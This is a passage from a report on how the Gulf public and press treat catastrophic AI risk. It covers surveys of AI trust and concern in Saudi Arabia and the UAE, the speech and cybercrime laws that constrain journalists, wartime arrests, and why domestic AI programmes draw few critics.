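Two public appeals had raised the same fears three years earlier. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Musk signed it. In May the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Amodei signed that statement.

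There is only limited, indirect evidence of how Gulf outlets covered the two appeals of 2023. Alasmari's collection of Saudi headlines from that year includes some from Asharq Al-Awsat and Al-Eqtisadiah, which both reported the warnings of 2026. But neither that study nor the conference abstract on Arabic-language broadcasters counts reports about extinction, so they cannot show whether the Gulf press gave the 2023 appeals less attention than the 2026 warnings.

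The warnings have become easier to report. The 2023 statement gave no probability or date, but in 2026 editors had an estimate of more than 10% and a period of ten years. Al-Eqtisadiah's headline gave the percentage, and Emarat Al Youm's gave the number of years. The people asking for restraint have also changed. Altman and Amodei did not sign the 2023 pause letter, but in September 2026 they and Musk all supported a slowdown.

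Emarat Al Youm wrote that the argument had shifted from whether AI poses a real danger to how serious the danger is. That may be true of the American and British researchers it quoted, but it quoted no one from the Gulf, so the article doesn't show that the argument has shifted there too.

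## What do people in the Gulf think of AI's risks?

People in Saudi Arabia and the UAE trust AI more than people in most other countries do, but they are almost as concerned about its risks. A general lack of concern about AI therefore probably doesn't explain why catastrophic risk is little debated. None of the main surveys asked people in the Gulf about extinction or loss of control, so it is unknown whether they fear a catastrophe in particular. The surveys also give no separate figures for Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain or Oman, where about a quarter of the Gulf's residents live.

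### High trust and high concern

The University of Melbourne ran the largest survey, which it funded jointly with the professional services firm KPMG. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 adults in 47 countries, with at least 1,001 in each. Panel members answered online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Saudi Arabia and the UAE were the only Gulf states in the sample.

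The researchers assigned each respondent one of four subjects: AI in general, generative AI (tools such as ChatGPT), AI in healthcare or AI in human resources. They then asked how willing the person was to trust it, how concerned they were about a list of possible harms, and how its benefits compared with its risks. The table combines the answers for all four subjects. Most of the Saudi figures come from KPMG's page on the results, but the figure for concern comes from Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia leads in AI optimism, investment, and adoption*. Most of the UAE figures come from the University of Melbourne and KPMG's two-page country summary, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025).

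| Answer | Saudi Arabia | UAE | All 47 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI | 62% | 65% | 46% |
| Accept or approve of AI | 84% | 86% | 72% |
| Benefits outweigh risks | 55% | 53% | 42% |
| Risks outweigh benefits | 21% | 25% | 32% |
| Concerned about negative outcomes | 73% | 75% | 79% |
| Regulation of AI is needed | 60% | 57% | 70% |
| Current safeguards are sufficient | 68% | 68% | 43% |

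Saudi Arabia and the UAE are well above the global figure on trust in AI, but only slightly below it on concern about its risks. The average scores also show that the two Gulf states differ from the West mostly in their enthusiasm. On a scale of 1 to 5, concern averaged 3.3 in both Gulf states and 3.4 in the United States and Britain. On a scale of 1 to 7, trust averaged 4.6 in Saudi Arabia and 4.8 in the UAE, compared with 3.8 in the United States and 3.9 in Britain.

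If 65% of respondents in the UAE are willing to trust AI and 75% are concerned about it, at least 40% hold both attitudes. The two are compatible because Gillespie and colleagues measured trust as willingness to rely on an AI system's output and to share information with it. An accountant in Dubai can rely on a chatbot to summarise a contract and still fear losing her job to it.

### Why reports of worry disagree

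Published figures for the share of people in the UAE who worry about AI range from about a quarter to three quarters, mainly because they measure different things.

The lower figure is the share who think the risks outweigh the benefits. Middle East AI News' *Middle East workers embrace AI revolution* treated it as the share concerned about negative outcomes, which makes Gulf residents seem much less worried than they said they were. The article also described the respondents as workers, although the survey covered adults in general. The question began "For you personally", so it was about AI's effects on respondents' own lives. Someone who finds AI useful at work but thinks it dangerous for the world could truthfully answer that the benefits outweigh the risks.

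The higher figure counts everyone who was concerned at least "to a moderate extent", so it includes many people who are only mildly uneasy. The average score was 3.3 out of 5, which is not a sign of alarm.

Gillespie and colleagues also asked about emotions, including worry. Their chart of each country's results has no numbers, so there is no exact figure for either Gulf state. Both are among the survey's 17 emerging economies, where 56% of respondents overall felt at least moderately worried, 82% optimistic and 74% excited. In all but three of the 47 countries surveyed, at least half of respondents felt worried.

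PwC's *Middle East Workforce Hopes and Fears Survey 2025* found that 29% of employees in the UAE felt worried about how AI might affect their work, and 58% felt excited. This question is narrower because it covers only work, which leaves out risks such as fraud and false information in the rest of people's lives.

### Which dangers people name

Worldwide, the most common concern in the Melbourne survey was cybersecurity, at 85%, followed by the loss of human contact, at 83%. Saudi Arabia was one of only five countries where job loss came first or tied for first, along with China, Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. In the UAE, the most common concern was either cybersecurity or the loss of human contact, as in most countries.

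Some of these concerns come from experience. Half of the respondents in the UAE said they had experienced or observed negative outcomes from AI, and 59% reported a loss of human interaction. Riyadh Daily says 56% in Saudi Arabia were concerned about the loss of human connection, but this is probably the share who reported experiencing it, like the UAE figure.

False information is another common worry. In the UAE, 73% of respondents were unsure whether they could trust online content because AI might have generated it, as were 68% in Saudi Arabia. 62% in the UAE and 56% in Saudi Arabia feared that AI could be used to manipulate elections. The Saudi figure is surprising because Saudi citizens elect no national officials. Respondents may have been thinking of elections abroad or agreed with a statement that sounded reasonable.

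A smaller survey, *Generative AI in Saudi Arabia* (AlDakheel, Alshehre and colleagues, 2026), analysed answers from 330 Saudi citizens aged 13 and over, collected between June and August 2025. The researchers, from Saudi Electronic University, shared the questionnaire on WhatsApp, LinkedIn and X and handed out brochures with a QR code at public venues in Riyadh. Asked to choose the statement that best described their view of generative AI, 65% of respondents chose a positive one, 31% a neutral one and 4% a negative one.

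Respondents could also select concerns from a list that included privacy, accuracy, unethical use, intellectual property, overreliance on AI, declining personal skills and job losses. Among those with a bachelor's degree, by far the largest group, about 54% selected overreliance and 47% declining skills. Fear of job loss was modest overall and highest among people with a master's degree, at 35%, but only 28 respondents had one. Concern about harmful use was low at every level of education.

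These results differ from the Melbourne survey, in which job loss was at or near the top of Saudi concerns. They also fit poorly with the preprint's abstract, which describes ethical misuse and job displacement as widespread concerns. But the two samples are very different. Nearly half of AlDakheel and colleagues' respondents were students, who may not have jobs. The Melbourne survey was open to foreign residents of Saudi Arabia, whose right to stay usually depends on their employment, so losing a job could harm them much more than it would a citizen. The method matters too, because a person who rates 13 risks one by one may express concern about all of them, while a person who ticks boxes will probably tick the few that come to mind most easily.

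Consumer polls suggest that people are more willing to take AI's shopping advice than to let it buy things for them. According to Fast Company Middle East's *AI is everywhere in the Middle East. Trust isn't*, the payments company Tabby surveyed more than 20,000 shoppers in Saudi Arabia and the UAE in 2026. It found that 43% had used AI to help decide what to buy, but only 30% fully trusted its recommendations. In Visa's UAE research the same year, 85% had used AI to help with shopping and 32% trusted an AI agent to complete the purchase.

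The reluctance to hand over a credit card is weak evidence about whether a shopper thinks people could lose control of AI altogether. The shopper wants control in the sense of approving the last step, but probably fears a wrong order or a stolen card number, and can cancel the order or call the bank.

The text of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data on AI, lists the UAE among countries where more than 60% of people expect AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. This figure is best left out of the comparison because the chart the text refers to shows answers to a different question, about whether AI policy should put scientific progress or the protection of industries first.

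### Extinction is missing from the questionnaires

The 13 risks in the Melbourne survey range from cybersecurity to environmental damage, but don't include extinction or loss of control. The closest items are "system failure" and "manipulation or harmful use", which concerned 79% and 81% of respondents worldwide. Respondents could be concerned about the second item because they fear that terrorists will use AI to design a virus or because they fear a fake call from the bank, and the results don't show which.

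Gillespie and colleagues drew up the list after pilot surveys with open-ended questions about AI's risks. Either few people in the pilots brought up extinction, or the researchers decided not to include it. An extinction item would also have been awkward because some respondents were answering about AI in human resources, which few people would expect to threaten humanity's survival.

AlDakheel and colleagues gave respondents more freedom by supplementing the list of concerns with three optional open-ended questions, where people could raise any danger. The recurring ideas they mention include cultural and ethical concerns, the need for tools designed for Arabic, expectations of regulation and fair access, but not catastrophe. However, the researchers asked for impressions of using AI tools, helpful initiatives and any other comments, which would naturally draw out everyday experiences.

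The polling company Ipsos runs the best-known international series on public feeling about AI, asking people every year whether AI products make them excited or nervous. Stanford HAI reproduces the 2025 results for 30 countries, none of them in the Gulf. CARMA's 2026 poll came closer to measuring Gulf views of AI's risks with its question about human oversight, but the published result does not show Saudis' answers separately.

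The two main surveys are also too old to show how people reacted to the extinction warnings of September 2026. Gillespie and colleagues finished collecting answers about 20 months earlier, and AlDakheel and colleagues about a year earlier. Opinions on AI can change quickly. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of people worried about AI rose from 49% to 62%. None of the 17 is in the Gulf, so these figures don't show whether worry has grown there.

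Even a direct question would need careful wording. People who have never thought about human extinction will usually still choose an answer if a questionnaire offers one, and a pollster could mistake those answers for settled opinions. Pollsters could reduce this risk by first asking an open question about what could go wrong with AI, and only then asking whether people think a catastrophe is likely. A third question could ask whether their own country's AI projects make a catastrophe more or less likely, which seems to be the topic people debate least in public.

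### Who answers online surveys

The Melbourne samples look quite different from the Gulf's population. In Saudi Arabia, 74% of respondents had a university degree, as did 82% in the UAE. The average age was 35 in both countries, and only 1% of respondents were 65 or older. The researchers matched their samples to official figures for gender, so the 68% share of men in the UAE sample largely reflects the country's many male foreign workers.

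The panel probably also contains too many keen users of AI. KPMG's *97 percent of UAE residents now use AI* (2025) gives a far higher figure than estimates based on Microsoft's data, which put use at just over half of the working-age population. The definitions differ, since the survey counted anyone who used AI for work, study or personal purposes, but a gap this large still suggests that it missed many people who rarely or never use AI. In the Melbourne data, people who used AI more also tended to trust it more (a correlation of 0.48), so a sample with too many users will tend to overstate trust.

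Gillespie and colleagues found that differences in age and education did not explain the differences between countries. This makes it less likely that the Gulf's high trust is only a result of having so many graduates in the samples. But adjusting for age and education cannot account for the opinions of people who were unable to take the survey. The researchers offered it in each country's native language or languages, with English as an alternative, so a Bangladeshi builder in Abu Dhabi who reads only Bengali probably could not have taken part.

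It is also unclear how many of the UAE respondents were citizens. The UAE summary repeatedly calls them "Emiratis", and Fast Company Middle East makes the same mistake, although KPMG's own press release calls them "residents". The published profile of the sample covers gender, age and education, but not nationality. If the sample reflected the population, only about 130 of its roughly 1,000 members would be citizens. Even with random sampling, a group that size would have a margin of error of nearly 9 points, too wide to show whether Emiratis feel differently from foreign residents.

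Combining citizens' and foreigners' answers hides their different stakes in AI. Citizens are more likely to identify with the national AI programme. A foreign engineer may be enthusiastic because AI work brought her to Abu Dhabi, and she may expect to leave before any long-term danger arrives.

AlDakheel and colleagues avoided this problem by removing non-Saudis from their sample. But their respondents volunteered after seeing a link or a brochure, and people interested in AI are more likely to do so. More than half were under 29, and nearly half lived in the central region, which includes Riyadh. The survey therefore represents educated, connected Saudis better than the nation as a whole.

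### Safe answers

Respondents may also say what they think the authorities want to hear, since all the Gulf states punish some kinds of public criticism. AlDakheel and colleagues promised anonymity, but such a promise helps only if respondents believe it. Online surveys help by removing the interviewer, but panel members have usually registered with a company and may suspect that somebody could trace their answers. Foreign residents have an extra reason for caution because they could lose the right to stay.

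Researchers can estimate how many people hide an opinion with a list experiment. They divide respondents at random into two groups. The first sees, for example, four harmless statements, and the second sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "The government is taking too many risks with AI". Each person reports how many statements they agree with, but not which ones. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement. If only 10% agree when the researchers ask directly, about 20% of people are hiding their opinion.

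The method needs large samples. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error would typically be about 12 points, so a survey of the Melbourne team's size could detect widespread concealment in one country but not a small amount. None of the Gulf surveys on AI appears to include such an experiment, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The survey's results offer some indirect evidence that fear distorts answers. Fear should affect answers about the government more than answers about technology. A Saudi can express worry about job losses without criticising anyone, but calling the current safeguards inadequate means criticising SDAIA, which is responsible for them. The results fit this expectation, since the two Gulf states differ from the global figure by only 4 to 6 points on concern about AI but by 25 points on whether current safeguards are sufficient.

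But sincere confidence in the government would produce the same pattern. The share of people who consider the safeguards sufficient is even higher in India (73%) and Nigeria (70%), where voters can remove their governments and often criticize them. A result like the Gulf's can therefore occur without fear, although fear may still contribute to it there.

Some respondents may also have a habit of agreeing with whatever statement they see. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are two of only four countries where most people said there was already too much regulation of AI. Yet most people in both also said that regulation was needed and that the existing rules were adequate. Someone who wanted fewer but better laws could hold all three views, but a habit of agreeing is a simpler explanation. Only 41% of respondents in the UAE were aware of any AI laws or policies in their country, so at least a quarter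 of the sample apparently approved of rules they did not know about.

The figures for concern are therefore more believable than those for satisfaction with the government. If fear or politeness affects the answers on concern, it probably lowers reported concern, because enthusiasm for AI is close to official policy in both countries. True concern could then be higher than 73 to 75%. Fear or politeness would be much more likely to distort answers about whether Humain or G42 adds to the danger of a catastrophe, since people would be judging companies that belong to the state or to the ruling family's circle.

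## What can a journalist in the Gulf safely write about AI?

Journalists in the Gulf can report foreign warnings about AI with little legal risk, as many did in September 2026. Criticising their own country's AI programme is riskier. Several clauses of Emirati law could apply to a journalist who writes that a state-backed AI model endangers the public, and the other five states have broad speech laws of their own. But no prosecution for criticising AI has come to light, so the legal limit is unclear. Most large outlets belong to governments, ruling families or state funds, some of which also own AI companies, so an editor may reject such criticism before it is published.

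### Owners with a stake in AI

The Public Investment Fund owns 51% of Humain and also controls the two largest Saudi media groups. One, the Saudi Research and Media Group (SRMG), publishes Arab News, Asharq Al-Awsat and Al-Eqtisadiah. SRMG is publicly traded, but the fund controls it indirectly through financial institutions tied to the state, according to State Media Monitor's *Saudi Research and Media Group (SRMG)* (2026). The other is MBC Group, whose associated news channels include Al Arabiya. The fund bought control of MBC from the finance ministry in September 2025 for $2 billion, according to Semafor's *Saudi's PIF takes stake in Middle East media giant* (2025). An Arab News editor who published an attack on Humain's safety record would be criticising a company with the same ultimate owner as the newspaper.

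In Abu Dhabi, news outlets have ties to the ruling family as well as the government. The government owns all of Abu Dhabi Media Network, which publishes Al-Ittihad, and appoints its board by decree, according to State Media Monitor's *Abu Dhabi Media Network (ADMN)* (2026). The National belongs to International Media Investments (IMI), which State Media Monitor's *UAE* (2026) links to Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a UAE vice president. His brother Sheikh Tahnoun controls the AI company G42. IMI also took full control of the news channel Sky News Arabia in 2026, when the British broadcaster Sky left their joint venture. Sky's half share had come with a formal barrier between the owners and the newsroom.

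The government of Dubai owns the publisher of Al Bayan and Emarat Al Youm and subsidises less than half of its budget, according to State Media Monitor's *Dubai Media Incorporated (DMI)* (2026). Qatar funds Al Jazeera.

Kuwait's and Bahrain's main dailies are privately owned, but their owners need the state's permission to publish. In August 2025 Kuwait revoked the licences of Al-Sabah newspaper and its television channel after stripping their owner of his citizenship, according to *Press crackdowns in Gulf spike following Iran war, risk becoming permanent* (2026) by the Committee to Protect Journalists, an American press freedom group. In April 2026 its information ministry referred seven outlets to prosecutors over inaccurate or unverified news. Bahrain suspended Al-Wasat, its leading independent newspaper, in 2017, and the paper never reopened.

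Ownership shows who could stop an article, but not how often they do. Each owner has reason to protect only its own country's projects. Al Jazeera has no stake in G42, and Al-Ittihad has none in Humain, so rivalry between the states could in principle produce some critical coverage. But the governments react to each other's media. During the war with Iran, the UAE blocked accounts belonging to several foreign journalists and outlets, including Al Arabiya, and accused them of spreading false information and insulting the state.

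### Emirati law and a hypothetical Falcon article

Two Emirati laws matter most to a journalist who publishes online. The UAE Government's *Federal Decree-Law No. (34) of 2021 On Countering Rumors and Cybercrimes* (2021) carries prison sentences. The other is a 2023 media law, whose fines the government set out in its *Regulation of Administrative Violations and Penalties* (2025).

Suppose a reporter in Abu Dhabi tests a new Falcon model and finds that users can remove its safeguards and get help making a pathogen. She writes on her newspaper's website that the model endangers the public and that TII was wrong to release it. TII announces that the model is safe. At least eight rules could apply.

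| Rule | What it covers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime law, Article 52 | False or misleading news, and reports contrary to official announcements | At least 1 year in prison and a fine of at least 100,000 dirhams ($27,000) |
| Cybercrime law, Article 25 | Publishing with intent to damage the reputation of the state or its institutions | Up to 5 years in prison and a fine of up to 500,000 dirhams |
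| Cybercrime law, Article 19 | Running a website that breaks the media content standards | Up to 1 year in prison, a fine of 30,000 to 300,000 dirhams, or both |
| Cybercrime law, Article 53 | Leaving "illegal content" online after an order to remove it | Fine of 300,000 to 1 million dirhams |
| Cybercrime law, Article 7 | Acquiring or publishing confidential government data without permission | At least 7 years in prison and a fine of 500,000 to 3 million dirhams |
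| Media fines, item 3 | "Disrespecting" the state's domestic or foreign policies | 50,000 to 500,000 dirhams |
| Media fines, item 13 | Material that may undermine the country's economic status | 20,000 to 150,000 dirhams |
| Media fines, item 17 | Failing to choose "appropriate persons" as guests or contributors | 5,000 to 50,000 dirhams |

Accuracy might not protect her under Article 52, which covers false reports, "tendentious" ones and those that contradict official announcements. She could be right about the safeguards and still contradict TII, although it is unclear whether a research institute's statement counts as an official announcement. The official English translation also leaves it unclear whether a false report must threaten harm, such as damage to the economy or public order, to be covered.

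Claims about catastrophe are especially hard to defend under a false-news law. The reporter can demonstrate that the model's safeguards can be removed, but she cannot prove that anyone will use it to start an epidemic. A court might treat her prediction as an opinion, but Article 52 contains no exemption for opinions. The minimum penalty rises to two years in prison and a fine of 200,000 dirhams if the article turns public opinion against a state body or she publishes it during a crisis or emergency.

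Whether she has broken Article 25 depends on her intention. She would say she wanted to protect the public, and a prosecutor might argue she wanted to embarrass TII. The text includes no test for a court to tell the difference.

The authorities would not need a conviction to have the article removed. The law counts as illegal any content that would reduce public confidence in how a government body does its work, whether or not it is true. Officials can order the newspaper to remove such content. The newspaper then has three working days to object to the same authorities, and a week without a reply counts as a refusal. A court hears any appeal in private, and its decision is final. For an established newspaper, a removal order may be more likely than a trial.

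The risk would be much greater if the reporter relied on TII's unpublished safety tests. Article 7 punishes anyone who acquires or publishes confidential government data without permission, and knowingly receiving it is also a crime. Article 22 might apply if she sent the results to a safety institute abroad, because it forbids giving any organisation unauthorised information that would harm the state's reputation. Developers often test dangerous abilities in private, so these two articles could prevent the press from reporting the evidence that a debate about Falcon would need.

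A journalist writing about a G42 data centre would also have to consider whether G42 is a government entity. The law counts a company as one if a public body owns at least 25% of it. TII clearly qualifies as a public body, but Sheikh Tahnoun's control of G42 does not by itself show that the state owns a quarter of the company. Even if G42 fell outside the definition, officials could treat criticism of its campus as disrespect for national policy.

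The law treats committing an offence in the course of one's job as an aggravating circumstance, which puts a professional journalist in a worse position than a hobbyist. It also applies to writers abroad whose work affects the UAE's interests. A person accused under Article 19, 25, 52 or 53 may be able to settle the case with a payment, but this option is not available under Articles 7 and 22.

Officials also have wide discretion over the media fines. The UAE Government's *Cabinet Resolution of 2025 Regarding the Administrative Violations and Penalties* (2025) sets four degrees of severity for the fines and lets the authority double a fine if the offender repeats the violation within a year. The law firm Bird & Bird noted in its guide to the penalties, *A game-enhancer, not a game-changer*, that it was unclear whether the new content committee would monitor the media actively or wait for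 complaints.

Since January 2026 a single body, the UAE's National Media Authority, has regulated the media and run the state news agency. One of its aims is to "unify the UAE's media discourse" (UAE Government, 2025). In one known case, which has little in common with the Falcon example, it suspended an advertiser's permit for three months in August 2026 over an offensive livestream (Ata, *Advertiser permit suspended for three months over offensive online content*, 2026).

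The cybercrime law could also hinder polling on catastrophic AI risk. Running an online survey without a permit can bring a prison sentence, a fine of 100,000 to 500,000 dirhams, or both. A newspaper would therefore need a permit to ask residents online whether they fear losing control of AI.

### Broad laws in the other five states

Saudi Arabia's Anti-Cyber Crime Law of 2007 set a maximum of five years in prison and a fine of 3 million riyals ($800,000) for online material that harms public order, religious values, public morals or privacy. The state uses it against satire as well as news. In April 2026 Meta said Saudi Arabia had cited the law in asking it to restrict 144 accounts and pages, some for political satire. Meta removed or restricted them, according to Amnesty International's *Gulf States* (2026). The counter-terrorism law is a more serious threat. The Committee to Protect Journalists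 traces the problem to the law's 2014 version, which widened the definition of terrorism enough to cover peaceful dissent.

A 2020 amendment to Qatar's penal code set a maximum of five years in prison for spreading false or biased news with intent to harm national interests or stir up public opinion. The country's 2014 cybercrime law also forbids content that harms "social values" or "public order". A forecast of an AI catastrophe might stir up public opinion, but a prosecutor would have to show that the writer intended harm.

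Kuwait tightened its laws during the war. A decree of March 2026 allows up to ten years in prison for spreading false rumours about military bodies, but it would not normally cover rumours about a commercial data centre. A broader change to the nationality law in April lets the government strip people of citizenship if it has "serious evidence" that they promoted principles likely to undermine the economic, social or political system. In Bahrain, prosecutors have often bypassed the press law and charged journalists with "spreading false news" or "inciting sedition" under the penal code or anti-terrorism law. Oman warned in March 2026 that people who published rumours or unverified information would be held legally accountable.

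These laws are so open to interpretation that journalists cannot tell from the wording what they may write about AI. SMEX (2026), a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, published a joint statement arguing that Gulf governments made their laws broad on purpose, so that they could apply them to any expression they found inconvenient. Journalists can therefore learn more from how the authorities apply the laws than from the text.

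### Arrests during the war with Iran

Gulf governments have used these laws on a large scale since the war began on 28 February 2026. Amnesty International counted more than 1,000 arrests across the Gulf over posts, videos and opinions related to the war. The table lists Amnesty's figures alongside the 2026 press freedom ranking by Reporters Without Borders (RSF), which ranks 180 countries from most to least free. The positions come from RSF's *Rangliste der Pressefreiheit 2026* (2026) and the changes from The New Arab's *Post-Assad Syria sees improvement in press freedoms amid worldwide decline* (2026).

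| State | RSF rank in 2026 (change in places) | Arrests or trials over war-related expression |
|---|---|---|
| Qatar | 75 (up 4) | 313 arrests announced by 9 March |
| Oman | 127 (up 7) | None announced |
| Kuwait | 136 (down 8) | Rulings on 204 defendants by 7 May |
| UAE | 158 (up 6) | At least 375 arrests announced by 8 April |
| Bahrain | 170 (down 13) | 47 arrests announced by 14 March; over 303 by 5 May, according to rights groups |
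| Saudi Arabia | 176 (down 14) | None announced; at least 3 foreigners detained |

The arrest figures cover different periods and count different things, so they do not show which state was harshest. They also don't follow RSF's ranking. Qatar, which RSF ranks as the freest of the six, announced 313 arrests in ten days, while Saudi Arabia, ranked the least free, announced none. One reason is that the ranking reflects the treatment of journalists over a longer period. In a statement on ReliefWeb (2026), RSF linked Saudi Arabia's fall in the ranking to violence against journalists in 2025, including the execution of the columnist Turki al-Jasser. The Saudi authorities had held al-Jasser since 2018, and a court convicted him of treason, foreign collaboration and endangering national security.

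Some of the people arrested had only shared what others had published. Ahmed Shihab-Eldin, a Kuwaiti-American journalist, was visiting family in Kuwait when he reposted images of the war from international media. Plain-clothes officers detained him on 3 March and held him for 52 days. A court acquitted him of one charge and suspended punishment on two others, and the government then revoked his citizenship. A policy analyst told CPJ that Kuwaiti media did not cover his case because of a ban on reporting state security cases.

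A Bahraini court sentenced the photojournalist Sayed Baqer Al-Kamel to ten years in prison after he filmed a residential area following an apparent strike and shared the footage. Another Bahraini, whom Amnesty International calls Ali, reposted a video of an attack on an American base and deleted it about three hours later. Police told him there had been a misunderstanding and had him sign a pledge of loyalty. Six weeks later the authorities revoked his nationality and then removed him from the country.

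Kuwait's State Security Court of Appeals jailed a former pilot for three years, according to Arab Times' *Former pilot jailed for three years for sedition, Iran hits support* (2026), but two weeks later it upheld several acquittals, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait Court upholds acquittals in supporting Iran strikes* (2026). An acquittal that comes after weeks in jail may do little to reassure a journalist deciding what to publish.

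None of the cases that Amnesty International and CPJ describe concerns criticism of AI. AI comes up only as a tool for committing the offence, because some of the accused had allegedly circulated AI-generated content. On 15 September, three days after Amodei called for a slowdown, the Emirati minister Noura Al Kaabi warned a Dubai summit that misinformation combined with AI could become a weapon, according to *Fake news treated as security threat during Iran war, says UAE minister* (Al Shouk, 2026). Her warning concerns what people might do with AI, and it treats uncontrolled information as part of the danger.

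The lack of an AI case is weak evidence that such criticism is safe. The two organisations were looking for cases about the war, and CPJ knows of arrests and fines that the people involved have kept quiet for fear of reprisals. There may also be no cases because hardly anyone has published an article that would test the law.

The wartime arrests are also an imperfect guide to peacetime writing about AI because governments had a military reason to stop people from filming missile strikes. An enemy can use the footage to correct its aim, but an essay on whether an AI model might deceive its operators gives no such help. Writing about data centres is a less clear case, because Iranian drones hit two of Amazon's in the UAE on 1 March, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* from RUSI, a British defence research institute. When Iranian media later reported a strike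 on an Oracle data centre in Dubai, the government's media office called the reports fake news, according to NDTV's *Oracle Office In Dubai Hit In Iran Strikes?*. A reporter who repeated the Iranian version would have contradicted an official announcement, which Article 52 forbids.

A journalist would probably risk more by describing how an AI campus could fail under attack than by discussing loss of control in general terms. Yet a serious article on who could shut down a frontier model in Abu Dhabi might need some of the same details, such as how operators access the machines and which safeguards depend on a single site.

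### Silence beyond what the law requires

The clearest evidence of self-censorship from the war concerns photographs. On 17 March state media reported that police in the UAE had arrested a journalist for filming in restricted areas. Some international news agencies then stopped publishing original pictures of damage in the country, according to Semafor's *Gulf media crackdown sanitizes images of the war* (2026). Pictures of unusually empty malls and beaches disappeared too, though they had no obvious military value. A few arrests over one kind of picture seem to have discouraged journalists from publishing others. The Emirati foreign ministry told Semafor that journalists "work and publish freely" within the law and that restrictions on filming are standard when security is heightened.

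Journalists have also described the pressure themselves, usually anonymously. Reporters across the region told CPJ they were withholding material or avoiding sensitive topics for fear of arrest. One in Qatar said the climate had pushed several journalists and columnists to stop reporting or using their social media accounts. Sources are also reluctant to talk. "No one speaks openly about what is happening or how they feel," a journalist in Riyadh told Amnesty International. In Bahrain, many people refused to talk to the media after a series of arrests, according to RSF's *Censored war*.

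These accounts come from advocacy groups that were looking for repression, and they concern a war. However, the BBC's *United Arab Emirates media guide*, which predates the war, also describes Emirati journalists as tending to censor themselves. There appears to be no systematic research on the Gulf's technology reporters. A useful study would ask them, anonymously, which AI stories they had dropped and why. Without one, it is unclear whether they avoid criticising their own countries' AI programmes out of fear or because the idea rarely occurs to them.

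The way journalists see their job is one of several influences, besides the law, that could discourage such articles. Ayish writes in *United Arab Emirates* that the state has entrusted the media with promoting economic growth, national identity and the country's political orientations since its foundation in 1971. Even without fear, a reporter who accepts that role may regard the national AI strategy as a project to explain to readers, much as Al-Attar and Al-Faisal did in their study of Emirati news sites.

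Money is another constraint on journalists. In April 2026 SRMG won a three-year contract from the Saudi culture ministry to run a television channel, worth more than 5% of the group's revenue a year, according to Argaam's *SRMG wins ministry contract to provide services for Thaqafeyah Channel* (2026). SRMG had lost 366 million riyals ($98 million) the year before, so it had good reason to keep the government as a customer. State companies and their foreign partners can also advertise, sponsor conferences and withdraw their money from a newspaper whose coverage they dislike. However, there is no direct evidence that an advertiser has stopped an article about AI in the Gulf.

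Technology reporters also depend on access. They need invitations to product launches, interviews with ministers and permission to enter data centres, and the same few institutions control all of these. A reporter who accused TII of recklessness might never be prosecuted, but Humain and G42 could stop returning her calls. Reporters in California face this pressure too, but they can turn to rival companies, former employees and independent organisations, which are much scarcer in the Gulf.

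Comparing outlets could help separate these influences. Gulf News is privately owned and Al Bayan belongs to the government of Dubai, but the same laws apply to both. If Gulf News published much more criticism of domestic programmes, ownership would probably matter more than the law. If neither published any, the cause could be the law, shared habits or a lack of interest among readers.

### Foreign companies are safer targets

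Gulf newspapers freely printed the claim that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", which seems inconsistent with the idea that press control keeps catastrophic risk out of public debate. Such warnings break no local taboo. Their targets are American companies, the critics are often those companies' own staff, and an editor can attribute every sentence to AFP or the BBC. Press control therefore cannot explain how much coverage the Gulf press gives foreign warnings.

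It also does little to explain why there is so little local opinion about the danger in general. A Saudi columnist who wrote that AI might escape human control, without mentioning Humain, would not insult any institution or contradict official policy. A determined prosecutor might accuse the columnist of spreading "terror among people", a phrase in the Emirati legal article on false news, but editors in the UAE printed headlines about the killing of all humans without apparent trouble. If few local writers take up the subject, it is probably for other reasons, such as a lack of local experts or the belief that Silicon Valley will decide the matter.

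Press control better explains why there is little argument about the Gulf states' own AI programmes. But coverage of a foreign company can also involve a home programme. If an article on OpenAI's safety record mentions that OpenAI is a partner in Stargate UAE, it also reflects on a project that the president of the UAE unveiled in person. A cautious editor can keep the article safe by cutting the paragraph that mentions the partnership, and readers won't know that anything was removed.

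Journalists can publish some criticism of even their own country's AI programmes. The National pointed out how much electricity the Abu Dhabi campus would use, and Arab News asked how much authority Saudi Arabia should give to machines. Both articles raised problems that engineers and managers can solve while the projects go ahead. But a journalist who writes that a project might contribute to a catastrophe is questioning whether the state should be building it at all.

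The law still allows more careful journalism. A reporter could ask TII which tests it ran on a Falcon model before releasing the weights, print the answer, and ask a foreign specialist whether those tests were adequate. She would not need to assert that the model was dangerous, contradict an official statement or publish a leaked document. The rule on choosing "appropriate" guests might make her editor hesitate to use the specialist, but no clause plainly forbids the questions.

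## Why do Gulf AI programmes have so few critics at home?

Gulf AI programmes have few critics at home partly because the governments that run them also employ, fund or license most of the people who might object. Political scientists explain this dependence with the theory of the rentier state, a state funded mainly by income from resources such as oil rather than by taxes on its citizens. The theory helps to explain why the Gulf has so few organisations that could campaign about AI. It explains less convincingly why so few individuals speak out about AI, because Gulf citizens have repeatedly criticised their governments over land, jobs and corruption.

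### How oil income weakens political demands

In economics, "rent" is income that comes more from owning something valuable, such as an oil field, than from working. *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi, 1987) defines a rentier state as one where rent dominates the economy and comes from abroad, only a few people help to generate it, and the government receives most of it. At the time, oil supplied more than 90% of government revenue in the Arab oil states but employed only 2 to 3% of the workforce.

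A government with a large foreign income barely needs to tax its citizens, and citizens who pay almost no tax have less reason to demand a say in how it spends the money. The government hands out part of the income as free services, cheap land and, above all, jobs. In Kuwait, 335,000 citizens worked in the public sector in 2018 and only 64,000 in the private (Hertog, *Reforming the Gulf rentier state*). Someone who wants a larger share of the income will usually gain more by getting close to an official than by organising with others in the same position.

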